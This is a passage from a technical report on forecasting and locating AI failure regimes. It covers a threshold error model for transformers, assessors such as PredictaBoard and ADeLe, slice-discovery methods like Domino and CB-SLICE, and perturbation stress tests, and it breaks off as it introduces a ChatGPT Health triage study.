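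One likely reason is that much everyday work has no automatic check. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, so developers can use it most easily where a program can verify success, as in coding and mathematics. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on the tasks in METR's update that require judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Users can usually tell beforehand whether a task has a checkable answer, so this feature, along with task length, can help them set the boundary of a safe operating domain.

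### "A Model of Errors in Transformers"

Simple repetitive tasks allow a closer look at how accuracy falls with length. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, studied tasks such as adding long numbers. Each step of an addition requires only one digit from each number and a carry. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, selects such details through a mechanism called attention. Raju and Netrapalli propose that attention also gives a little weight to irrelevant digits, and that these small errors build up over a long input. They make four assumptions:

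1. On a given task, the language model behaves like a small transformer whose parameters differ slightly from those of an ideal one that never errs.
2. It produces a wrong token when the distance between its internal result and the ideal one exceeds a threshold, τ.
3. The largest such deviation during an answer has q independent components, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and variance v.
4. The variance grows with the length of the task, c, as v = σ²c²ᵅ, where σ sets the amount of noise and α how fast it accumulates.

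Together, these give the accuracy a, the chance that the whole answer is correct:

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²ᵅ)) / Γ(q/2).

Here r = qσ²/τ² is a noise rate, which compares the noise with the threshold, and q is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. The function γ(x, y) is the integral of tˣ⁻¹e⁻ᵗ from t = 0 to y, and Γ(x) is the same integral taken to infinity. Their ratio is the probability that the deviation stays below the threshold. Raju and Netrapalli set α to 1, which means the errors reinforce one another instead of partly cancelling out.

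When q = 2, the formula simplifies to a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). The table compares the accuracy this gives for r = 0.0001 with the accuracy under independent errors, at an error rate that makes the two equal at length 100.

| Length | Independent errors | Threshold model |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 91% | Almost 100% |
| 50 | 80% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 40% | 22% |

With independent errors, each extra step reduces accuracy from the start. In the threshold model, accuracy stays close to 100% up to a certain length and then falls quickly, so limiting the safe operating domain to shorter tasks can exclude most of the errors.

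Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, using about 200,000 prompts. The eight tasks were list reversal, repeated linear calculations, a dynamic programming problem, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, multiplication and three kinds of addition. The formula matched the results well in almost every case, while (1 − r)ⁿ did not. But they fitted r and q separately for each model and task, so predicting a curve with the formula requires measuring part of it first. Setting α to ½ fitted the results about as well as setting it to 1. The results therefore support the shape of the curve more strongly than the explanation of how noise accumulates.

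The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths, which would violate the first assumption. When they prompted it to use a digit-by-digit method, without using the word "addition", its accuracy followed the formula's curve. This supports their explanation, but the failure on ordinary addition shows that a smooth curve for one model does not guarantee one for a stronger model.

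The length of these tasks is easy to measure, and the stronger model stays accurate on longer ones. For list reversal, the fitted values imply that accuracy falls to 50% at about 66 items for Flash and about 170 for Pro. For 99% accuracy, the limits are about 34 and 64 items, though Flash's true limit is probably lower because the formula overestimates its accuracy on short lists. Pro's advantage is thus smaller at the reliability a safe domain would require. A model can avoid most of these errors by writing code to do the calculation.

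### Shortcuts in medical images

An image classifier trained to detect a disease learns whatever separates the labels in its training data, including cues unrelated to the disease. Such a cue, called a shortcut, works as long as it accompanies the label, and the model fails on images where the cue is missing.

The chest drain in the pneumothorax study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues is a well-documented example. A drain can be easier to see than the faint edge of a collapsed lung. The model still reached an AUROC of 0.77 on cases without a drain. A model that looked only for drains would score about 0.5 on those cases, so this one had probably learned something about the lung as well.

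The shortcut may not explain the whole gap. Doctors often leave a small collapse undrained, so the untreated cases may also have been harder to see. Digitally removing the drain from an image and checking whether the model's score falls would help separate the two explanations.

Anyone can see a chest drain in an image before running the model, but someone has to suspect that it matters. Other shortcuts, such as differences between scanners, may be invisible to the user. A larger model will not necessarily do better, because it too can improve its training score by using a cue that predicts the label in the training data. A more direct remedy is to change the data, for example by adding many untreated cases of collapsed lung and images of drains in patients without one.

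## Can failure be predicted case by case before the system answers?

A short question about an obscure subject has one feature that makes success more likely and another that makes failure more likely. Anyone deciding whether to give it to a system needs one number that accounts for all its features.

An assessor can estimate the chance that a system will answer a question correctly before the system answers it. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) defines an assessor as a function a(x) that takes the features x of an instance and returns a value between 0 and 1, the estimated chance of success. To train one, developers run the system on many questions with known answers, often thousands, and record which it gets right. They then train a standard classifier to predict those results from the questions' features, and check its predictions on questions they held back.

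The assessor does not need the system's answer, so an operator can reject a case before running the system, and a persuasive wrong answer cannot distort the forecast. People are poor at making such forecasts. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which participants predicted GPT-4's successes only marginally better than chance.

Many assessors use *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. People can learn little from reading these numbers, and forecasts based on them tend to become unreliable on new kinds of task.

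### Rating what a question demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) tried features that people can read. Its method, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), rates each question on 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, finding details in a text and working out what other people believe. Five cover knowledge of areas such as the natural sciences or everyday life. The last two are atypicality, which is how unlikely the question is to have appeared elsewhere, and volume, which is based on how long a competent person would need to answer it. These two correspond roughly to the rarity and length discussed in the previous section.

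Each scale has a written rubric with levels from 0 (no demand) to 5+ and three sample questions per level. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* explains that levels 1 to 5 on most knowledge scales run from elementary school to graduate study. One question about a 58-year-old man scored 5 for applied sciences (which include medicine), 4 for natural sciences, 3 for logical reasoning and 2 for quantitative reasoning.

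A 19th feature, unguessability, is the percentage chance of getting the question wrong by guessing. It is 75 for a multiple-choice question with four equally plausible options and close to 100 for a good open-ended one.

GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues then ran 15 language models on all the questions, from Babbage-002, which got 10% right, to OpenAI's o1, which got 84%.

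### How a characteristic curve gives an ability

A *characteristic curve* shows how a model's success rate falls as the demand on one scale rises. Simply grouping questions by their level on that scale would be misleading, because a question at level 2 for natural sciences may be hard for its level-5 logic. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore keep a question only if no other demand exceeds its level on the scale in question. For natural sciences, this leaves 3,785 questions. They work out the success rate at each level and fit an S-shaped curve,

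P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(a − l))),

where l is the demand level, k the steepness of the curve and a the model's ability. When l equals a, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is ½. The ability is thus the level at which the model succeeds half the time. For Llama-3.1-405B on natural sciences, it is 4.3.

The choice of 50% follows a convention in psychometrics, the science of mental testing. The curve is steepest at that point, so a small change in demand changes the success rate most there. Unlike average accuracy, the ability does not depend on how many hard questions a test contains. For example, Llama-3.1-405B got 62% of the natural-science questions right. If a tester repeated the level-5 questions 500 times, the model's average would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level would stay the same, and so would its ability.

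The 18 abilities form a profile that one can compare with the demands of a new question. In the paper's example, a model with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) on four scales is given a question with demands (0, 4, 1, 0). The model exceeds the demands on the first, third and fourth scales by 1, 3 and 2 levels, but falls two levels short on the second, so the prediction is failure. It would have a much better chance on a version of the question that demanded only level 2 on the second scale.

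Turning such a comparison into a probability is harder. In the supplement to the *Nature* version of the paper (2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues test a formula that applies the curve above, with k = 1, to each gap and averages the results. For the four gaps in the example, the curve gives 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. Their geometric mean is 52%, or about even odds of success, even though one demand is far beyond the model. The full formula also includes guessability, which this example leaves out. Over the whole data set, the geometric mean gave an AUROC of 0.74, but its forecasts were off by about 21 percentage points on average.

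The curves can also attribute a failure to the wrong ability. *Tracking AI progress* gives the example of a model with ability 6 in formal sciences and 1 in natural sciences, facing a question that requires level 4 in formal sciences and level 3 in natural sciences. The model probably fails because its natural-science ability is too low. But the method counts this as a failure at level 4 in formal sciences, and leaves the question out of the natural-science curve because the formal-science demand is higher.

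### Forecasts on familiar and new tasks

For their main forecasts, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues trained an assessor for each language model. Each assessor is a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, and uses only the 19 ratings as inputs. They compared this approach with a random forest that used embeddings and with a small Llama model fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text. The table shows each method's AUROC, averaged over the 15 language models with more weight on the more accurate ones.

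| Questions | 19 ratings | Embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| From tasks held out of training | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| From benchmarks held out of training | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

These figures are from the 2025 preprint. The averages for the 19 ratings in the *Nature* supplement are 0.838, 0.811 and 0.747, so the result did not change.

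On familiar tasks, the ratings ranked questions no better than the fine-tuned Llama did, but they were better calibrated. Their forecasts differed from actual success rates by about 1 percentage point on average, compared with 4 for Llama. The ratings did rank questions better on new material, which is what matters to a user with a new kind of work. On held-out benchmarks, embeddings were no better than guessing on average, and for GPT-4o they were worse (0.40), probably because patterns learned in training led to wrong predictions on the new questions.

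The averages combine very different results for individual models. The AUROC of the ratings fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on held-out benchmarks for GPT-4o, and from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1. The drop for most of the other reasoning models was nearly as large as o1's.

Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o perform on new tasks. This often-repeated figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88, which is not an accuracy and applies to familiar tasks.

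Using many scales improves predictions modestly on new material. An assessor given only GPT-4o's rating of each question's difficulty, from 1 to 5, reached an AUROC of 0.73 on familiar tasks and 0.70 on held-out benchmarks. An assessor given only atypicality, volume and unguessability reached 0.74 and 0.64. Much of the predictability on familiar tests therefore comes from how the question is posed, and that information helps less on unfamiliar ones.

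### What an AUROC of 0.75 means in practice

Suppose a system would get 800 of 1,000 cases right, and an operator hands a person the cases that an assessor rates least likely to succeed. The table shows three possible cut-offs for an assessor with an AUROC of 0.75, assuming that its scores for successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width.

| Failures caught | Handed over: would fail | Handed over: would succeed | Kept: wrong | Kept: right | Error rate on kept cases |
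|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 136 | 100 | 664 | 13% |
| 80% | 160 | 364 | 40 | 436 | 8% |
| 95% | 190 | 604 | 10 | 196 | 5% |

The assessor is useful for reducing errors but much less useful for making them rare. With the first cut-off, the person reviews fewer than a quarter of the cases and catches half the failures. To cut the error rate from 20% to 5%, the operator has to give up about four fifths of the cases, most of which the system would have got right. Cutting it to 1% would leave the system about four cases in 1,000 to answer.

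A better assessor, with an AUROC of 0.84, would catch 80% of the failures while handing over 229 cases that the system would have got right, instead of 364.

### PredictaBoard

Pacchiardi and colleagues designed PredictaBoard to measure this trade-off by scoring a language model and an assessor as a pair. The tester rejects the cases with the lowest forecasts first and plots the model's accuracy on the rest, which gives an *accuracy-rejection curve*. The curve shows the largest share of cases the pair can accept while keeping errors within a chosen tolerance. The researchers call this share the predictably valid region, and this report calls it the coverage at a given error rate.

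One study paired each of 41 language models with 12 simple assessors, for a total of 492 pairs. The assessors used features of the question's text to predict whether the model would answer correctly. They were trained on part of MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Most had AUROCs close to 0.5, which is chance level, and only a few came near 0.7.

The best pairs did well at a tolerance of 20% errors, as expected, since the most accurate model already got 75% of the questions right. Coverage dropped sharply at 10%, and at tolerances stricter than 5% it was close to zero for every assessor. The best pair at one tolerance was not always the best at another, so an operator should compare pairs at the error rate the work requires. The same assessors had even lower coverage on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

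Embeddings did much better in the ADeLe study, with an AUROC of about 0.8 on familiar tasks. One likely reason is that ADeLe mixes 20 benchmarks of very different difficulty. Suppose an assessor predicts success only from which benchmark a question comes from, and the system gets 90% right on one benchmark and 30% on another. With 100 questions from each, the assessor's AUROC would be 0.81. An operator whose cases are all of one kind could not benefit from such differences, and might get a much lower AUROC than ADeLe's 0.84 even on familiar work.

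### Forecasts for a new model from 100 questions

Most assessors need a long record of results from the model whose success they forecast, which a new model doesn't have. In *100 instances is all you need* (2024), Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo proposed training one assessor on the results of many earlier models. The new model answers only a small reference set of questions. The assessor then uses those results and the features of another question to forecast the model's success on it.

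Assessing each new release therefore takes less work, but Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues list the method among the assessors that extrapolate poorly to unfamiliar tasks. A small reference set also contains few failures. A model that is wrong 5% of the time would make about five mistakes on 100 questions, too few to reveal a weakness that earlier models did not share.

Pooling results from many models does not by itself improve the forecasts. When Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues trained a single assessor on all 15 models, with 15 times as much data, it had almost the same AUROCs as the separate assessors for each model. The ability profiles also barely changed when they cut the question set to 6,179 by removing most questions with nearly identical demands. Testers can therefore save effort by choosing varied questions, but a full ADeLe profile still requires thousands.

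### Stronger models and harder questions

None of the 15 models in the ADeLe study is newer than early 2025. *Tracking AI progress* covers 21 models and finds that the best now exceed level 5 in every group of scales. No question is rated above 5, so these ability estimates are extrapolations. They also depend on the curve-fitting method, which adds an imaginary point with no successes at level 20 and gives it half the total weight. The analysis leaves out Claude models and covers only text questions answered without tools, so it provides little evidence about the agents that many people now use.

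The shortage of hard questions also affects the forecasts, because an assessor learns where a model fails from examples of failure, and a strong model rarely fails on easy questions. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues think this partly explains why forecasts for the reasoning models became so much worse on held-out benchmarks. They propose adding harder questions and a second rubric that would divide the present top level into levels from 5 to 10+.

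Some failures may come from a model's tendencies rather than a lack of ability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to propensities, which are tendencies such as risk aversion. More ability normally helps, but too much or too little of a tendency can cause failure. For example, a model might have to choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average ($15), but a very cautious model would take the first and a reckless one the third.

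The researchers therefore multiply a rising curve by a falling one, so that the chance of success is highest within a band:

P(success) = A · σ(k(θ − b₁)) · σ(k(b₂ − θ)).

Here θ is the strength of the propensity, b₁ and b₂ are the limits of the band, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and A scales the peak to 1. Propensities and abilities together predicted success better than either alone. But the researchers had pushed the models towards an extreme, so the improvement may be smaller for models in ordinary use.

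### Ratings by a language model

ADeLe relies on a language model to rate every question, which could introduce errors. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings with the consensus of five people. Agreement averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. Some ratings still differed widely. For example, the human raters gave a question about the results of fertilisation level 0 for applied sciences, while GPT-4o gave it level 4.

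The forecasts depend little on which capable model does the rating. The AUROC on held-out benchmarks was 0.74 with DeepSeek-V3 in place of GPT-4o, and 0.71 with a small Llama model. GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models under test, but its disagreements with the human raters were almost uncorrelated with its own failures.

A more basic limit is that two wordings of the same request normally receive the same ratings. If a model passes one and fails the other, as GPT-5 often did in the tests with ten versions of each prompt, an assessor using only these ratings can't predict which wording will fail. Signals from inside the system may help here.

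### From a 50% ability to a safety limit

A model with an ability of 4.3 fails half the questions at level 4.3, so its ability score, like METR's 50% time horizon, is not a safety limit. How far below that score an operator must stay depends on how steep the curve is. The table gives the highest permissible level for an ability of 4.3 at two illustrative values of k.

| Required success rate | Highest level if k = 1 | Highest level if k = 2 |
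|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 90% | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| 95% | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 99% | None | 2.0 |

A model with the shallower curve would fail more than 1% of the time even on questions rated zero on the demand scale. Two models with the same ability can therefore have very different safe operating domains.

Each of these limits also applies to only one scale, so a question close to the limit on several scales is likely to be riskier than any single curve shows. An operator could instead set a limit on the assessor's combined forecast, such as accepting only questions with at least a 99% chance of success. That would require accurate calibration near 100%, but the ADeLe forecasts were off by about 4 percentage points on average on held-out benchmarks. An error of that size could turn a forecast failure rate of 1% into an actual rate of 5%, so the operator would still have to measure the failure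 rate on new cases that pass the limit.

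## How are failure regimes found when nobody knows where to look?

An assessor can warn about one case at a time, but a written operating domain needs regions people can describe, such as "patients without a chest drain". A radiologist found that region by looking through a model's mistakes. Researchers have since tried to automate the search for such *slices*, coherent subsets of test data on which a model may do badly. Their methods use recorded attributes, clusters of similar cases, or guesses written in ordinary language.

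### Searching recorded attributes

When every test case comes with a list of attributes, a program can try them singly and then in combination. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, describe a program called Slice Finder that does this as follows:

1. Turn each attribute into categories, for example by replacing exact ages with ranges.
2. For each category, compare the model's average loss (a penalty for wrong predictions) on the matching cases with its average loss on all the others.
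3. Keep the slices where this gap, expressed as an effect size, exceeds a chosen threshold.
4. Test those slices for statistical significance, largest first, and report the ones that pass.
5. Add one more attribute to each slice that did not qualify, and repeat. Skip any combination that lies inside a slice already reported.

The effect size is

φ = √2 · (L_S − L_rest) / √(σ²_S + σ²_rest),

where L is the average loss and σ² its variance, inside the slice S and in the rest of the data. The significance test (Welch's t-test) divides the same gap by √(σ²_S/n_S + σ²_rest/n_rest), where n is the number of cases, so a large gap in a handful of cases does not pass.

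Suppose a model misreads 87 of 2,000 photographs of road signs. Each error counts as a loss of 1, and the effect-size threshold is 0.4.

| Slice | Cases | Errors | Error rate | Error rate elsewhere | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 400 | 39 | 9.8% | 3.0% | 0.28 |
| Rain | 500 | 42 | 8.4% | 3.0% | 0.23 |
| Temporary sign | 40 | 4 | 10.0% | 4.2% | 0.23 |
| Night and rain | 100 | 30 | 30.0% | 3.0% | 0.78 |
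| Temporary sign and rain | 4 | 2 | 50.0% | 4.3% | 1.20 |

No single attribute reaches the threshold, so the program tests pairs next. "Night and rain" qualifies easily, with a t-value of 5.9. "Temporary sign and rain" has the largest effect size, but its t-value of about 1.8 is not significant with four cases.

The order in which Slice Finder tests slices favours large ones. *AutoSlicer* (2022) describes a similar search with an explicit minimum size. A minimum of 50 would remove temporary signs at the first step, along with every combination that includes them, since a combination can't be larger than any of its parts. This saves a lot of computing, but the search can't find a region smaller than the minimum, however dangerous its errors.

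The threshold also affects which region an operator excludes. At 0.2, the program would report "night" and "rain" separately and never examine the pair. An operator who excluded all night photographs and all rain photographs would lose 800 photographs instead of 100, and the error rate on the rest would be 3% either way.

Chung and colleagues tested Slice Finder by planting slices in data, flipping half the labels in randomly chosen groups. It recovered them more accurately than a decision tree, which can't report overlapping slices, and much more accurately than ordinary clustering. Clusters of similar cases had average effect sizes near zero, so similarity alone was a poor guide to failure. (The program also adjusts for the number of slices it tests.)

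### Domino's mixture model

Photographs and scans rarely come with a full list of attributes. If nobody recorded which road photographs show snow, searching the recorded attributes can't reveal that a model does worse on snow. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) therefore starts from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each input. It uses a model that makes the embeddings of images and text comparable, so a photograph of snow and the word "snow" get similar numbers.

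Domino then sorts the test cases into groups. It assumes that each group j has its own typical content, its own mix of correct labels and its own mix of predictions, and it looks for the groups that make the data most probable. The probability it assigns to one case is

Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(z | Sⱼ) · [P(y | Sⱼ) · P(ŷ | Sⱼ)]^γ,

where Sⱼ means membership of group j, z is the embedding, y the correct label and ŷ the model's prediction. With γ at 0, Domino groups cases by content alone. A higher γ favours groups that share a kind of mistake, such as collapsed lungs that the model called normal.

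To describe a group, Domino averages the group's embeddings, subtracts the average for its most common class, and picks the phrase whose embedding best matches what remains. Without the subtraction, the best description of a group of collapsed lungs might be "collapsed lung". A user would need this description because membership of the group depends on the correct label, which nobody knows when the system is in use.

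Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino, a method for finding groups of inputs on which a model often fails. They built 1,235 tests from photographs, chest X-rays and brain recordings, each with a trained or simulated model that had a known weakness caused by a misleading cue, a kind of case that was rare in training, or wrong training labels. Domino identified 36% of the groups affected by these weaknesses, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. It also suggests phrases to describe each group it finds. In the photograph tests, the top-ranked phrase was the group's name or a synonym 35% to 41% of the time, depending on the type of weakness.

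*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) compares Domino with PlaneSpot, Spotlight and the paper's own method, MCSD. MCSD links each case to its nearest neighbours in the embedding, then selects a set of limited size that combines high loss with many links between its members. The table shows Precision@10, the share of a discovered group's ten most typical cases that belong to the planted slice.

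| Method | Misleading cue | Rare in training | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 26% | 18% | 29% |
| Spotlight | 32% | 29% | 43% |
| Domino | 36% | 53% | 52% |
| MCSD | 47% | 61% | 61% |

Even with MCSD, about four or five of the ten cases fall outside the planted slice. Yu and colleagues point out that such tests depend on existing labels, so a method gets no credit for finding a real weakness that nobody labelled. The scores may therefore understate what the methods find, but they give little reason to trust a discovered slice without checking it.

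### Whether people describe the slices correctly

A description can fit every image in a slice even when the model is no more likely to fail on images matching that description. Suppose a model misses 20 of 200 giraffes standing behind fences, a miss rate no higher than for other giraffes. An algorithm that favours errors could group those 20 misses into one slice, and anyone looking at that slice would wrongly blame the fences.

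*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) measured how often this happens. The researchers trained a model to detect objects in everyday photographs, without planting any weakness, and chose five kinds of object: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each kind, they took four slices from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and four random samples of the model's misses. Fifteen computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning each saw 12 of these 60 sets, without knowing which method produced each one. The students looked at 20 images per set, wrote down where they thought the model did badly, and marked the images that matched their description.

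The researchers then searched for up to 40 photographs matching each of the 180 descriptions, whether or not the model had got them right. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on that kind of object in general. They found enough photographs to check 136 descriptions.

| Source of the images | Correct descriptions |
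|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random misses | 35% |

Domino clearly helped, but more than a quarter of the descriptions based on its slices were wrong. PlaneSpot's advantage over random misses was not statistically significant. The students had no easy way to tell which descriptions to trust. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot slices. The three students who saw each slice all gave the same description for only a quarter of the slices.

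Checking a description requires a sample of cases that match it, including those the model gets right. This takes much less work than collecting new training data or restricting a system's use. The study used familiar objects and students who build models, so radiologists looking at scans might do better or worse.

### Writing the hypothesis first

A newer approach starts with a description of a possible difficulty and then looks for matching cases. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to models that locate objects in images, whose failures often depend on how objects are arranged. Given a short account of the task, a language model suggests likely difficulties, such as "bicycle lying on the ground". A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, also describes parts of sample images, and the language model uses recurring features in those descriptions to suggest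 more difficulties.

The vision-language model then scores how well each object fits each hypothesis, from 0 to 1, using the relative probabilities it gives to answering "yes" and "no". If the hypothesis describes a real weakness, errors should become more common as the score rises. GH-ESD sorts the objects that score above 0.5, measures the slope of error against score in successive windows, and keeps the hypothesis if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2. This is meant to reject hypotheses that only seem to fit because the vision-language model misjudged the images. But a window can contain as few as five objects, and taking the steepest slope from many small windows makes a hypothesis more likely to pass by chance. Zhang and colleagues also offer a stricter version that requires a strong and statistically significant rank correlation.

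To test GH-ESD, Zhang and colleagues defined 42 error slices from the mistakes of five models, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching images to them. The method reached a Precision@10 of 0.73 on object detection, against 0.63 for the best alternative. The test is easier than real use because the researchers replaced the models' predictions outside the 42 slices with the correct answers. This removed scattered errors, which could have suggested false patterns.

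*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) takes its descriptions of failures from the model itself. It needs a *concept bottleneck model*, which first predicts named concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry" when classifying skin lesions, and then chooses a label using only those predictions. CB-SLICE finds the concepts whose values most affect the label in misclassified cases. It clusters these cases by the model's scores for those concepts, then describes each cluster by the concepts that most determine membership.

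In tests with known weaknesses, CB-SLICE's Precision@10 ranged from 0.83 to 1.00 on models that learned concepts and labels together, compared with 0.41 to 0.86 for Domino. It also found a weakness that nobody had planted. When adding two handwritten digits, the model often misread a 3 on the right as a 2 and answered 5 instead of 6.

Like a catalogue of error types, CB-SLICE uses only mistakes, so it can't give the error rate in a region. One of its slices consists of land birds that the model misclassified as water birds, with "lake" among the concepts. Yet the model correctly classified about 80% of land birds photographed against water. The errors also involved the model's prediction that the bird was medium-sized, which was true of few land birds in the data. An operator would have to measure accuracy on all land birds matching the slice's description before excluding any. The method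 also requires a list of concepts that covers the causes of failure, which is hard to provide for a weakness nobody has thought of.

### Image quality and other hidden causes in medical scans

In *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) extended Domino to use the other data that hospitals often hold alongside images. They combined embeddings of chest X-rays, radiologists' reports and technical records, then looked for words that were more common in the reports or records of misclassified cases. To test the method, they planted one weakness of each type and trained 100 models for each.

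When the weakness was a rare side view, Precision@10 was 0.62 from images alone and 0.91 from technical records alone. The records state the view, so a simple attribute search could have found this slice too. When the weakness was a misleading cue (tubes and other devices in the image), images combined with records did best, scoring 0.64 compared with 0.57 for images alone. Wrong training labels were harder to detect, and only three of the seven combinations beat a baseline that pooled all the errors without forming slices. Radiology reports are useful for an audit, but a radiologist writes them after reading the scan, so they can't help decide beforehand whether to run a model on it.

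*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (Halimi, Themyr and Abreu, 2026) raises a more basic objection to clustering embeddings. Training tends to make a network discard variation that doesn't matter for its task, such as noise from a particular scanner. Its embeddings may then lose the information needed to group poor-quality images together, even if poor quality causes errors. For example, the embedding of a blurred image of a diseased lung might be close to those of healthy lungs.

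Their alternative works directly from the pixels. It uses a Fourier transform to split each image into patterns from coarse to fine, records the average strength at each level of detail as a profile, and clusters images with similarly shaped profiles. A hospital could compute this profile before running any model. AUROC varied more between these clusters than between random groups of the same sizes and label mix, sometimes nearly twice as much.

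The contrast was largest for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in one set of X-rays, where AUROC was 0.645 in the worst slice and between 0.824 and 0.863 in groups defined by age, sex or view. That slice appears to be a pool of leftover images from clusters with fewer than ten members, since their AUROCs are the same. Its images may share little except being unusual. In another hospital's data, AUROC on the leftover images was higher than average for two of the three conditions, so an unusual profile doesn't reliably mean worse performance.

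Halimi and colleagues compared their method with recorded attributes and two outlier detectors, but not with clustered embeddings, so they did not test their objection directly. Eyuboglu and colleagues' results support part of it. In photographs, clustering a trained classifier's own activations gave a Precision@10 nearly 15 percentage points lower than clustering embeddings from other models. The gap was much smaller for failures caused by misleading cues, which a classifier must represent in order to use. Embeddings from a separate model may therefore reduce the problem, unless that model also learned to ignore image quality.

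Another way around the objection is to estimate image quality directly. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Metadata*, train models to infer missing attributes, such as focus, lighting or the patient's age group, from the image. They calibrate these estimates on a small set of images with recorded values, then compare error rates between the inferred groups. When they used the groups to guide five existing training methods on three datasets, accuracy in the worst group rose in 14 of 15 combinations, which suggests that the groups capture real weaknesses. Average accuracy fell in four combinations. The results are easier to interpret than a Fourier profile, but someone must first think of focus or lighting as a possible cause.

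### Stress tests and collapse points

A tester who suspects a cause can create the difficulty deliberately and increase it step by step. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, did this with 100 grade-school mathematics problems. A language model rewrote each problem, and automatic checks rejected versions that changed the answer. Golsefid assigned most versions to one of five levels by how much the text had actually changed, not by how much change the prompt had requested.

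A model's *collapse point* for one kind of difficulty is the lowest level at which its accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the original problems. GPT-4o mini solved 89% of the originals, so it collapses when its accuracy drops below about 71%. The table gives results for four models from 2024 and 2025, and a dash means the model never collapsed.

| Difficulty | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
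|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | – | – | – | – |
| Changed formatting | – | – | – | – |
| Spelling errors and other noise | – | – | – | 2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | – | – | 1 | – |
| Extra background | – | – | 3 | – |
| Conflicting instructions | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

These tests give better evidence of cause than a slice does because the underlying problems stay the same and the added text is the main difference. Photographs taken at night, by contrast, may differ from daytime ones in many ways. The collapse points also show that models have different weaknesses. GPT-4o mini solved more of the original problems than Phi-4-mini but was much more easily distracted by irrelevant sentences.

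No model's performance collapsed when prompts were reworded, although in the tests described earlier, GPT-5 often failed at least one of ten versions of a prompt. Average accuracy can stay steady while answers to individual questions switch between right and wrong.

Golsefid also made some problems unanswerable and counted a response as correct if it pointed this out. When the problem rested on an impossible premise, three of the models pointed this out only 7% to 8% of the time, and Phi-4-mini did so 47% of the time. The five levels in this test are different kinds of unanswerable question, not increasing amounts of one difficulty, so a collapse point is little help in deciding where to set a limit.

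Even for the other difficulties, a collapse point is too lenient to mark the edge of a safe operating domain. o4-mini's error rate could go from 2% to nearly 22% before the rise counted as a collapse. Phi-4-mini never collapsed when the formatting changed, but it got 28% of the original problems wrong.

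## How can a real failure regime be told from an artefact of the test?

A stress test or a search for high-error slices can only suggest a failure regime, because the errors may come from a few unusual cases, a disputed answer key or the required reply format rather than a weakness of the system. An operator who confuses these causes will either give up a region where the system works or trust it where it fails. In one prominent study of a chatbot's medical advice, the researchers published their test cases and a second team reran them, so we can see how much of a reported failure rate came from each source.

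### The ChatGPT Health study

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health advice to the public, in January 2026. Within weeks, the company reported about 40 million daily users, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested the product's *triage*, meaning its advice on how urgently a person should seek care.

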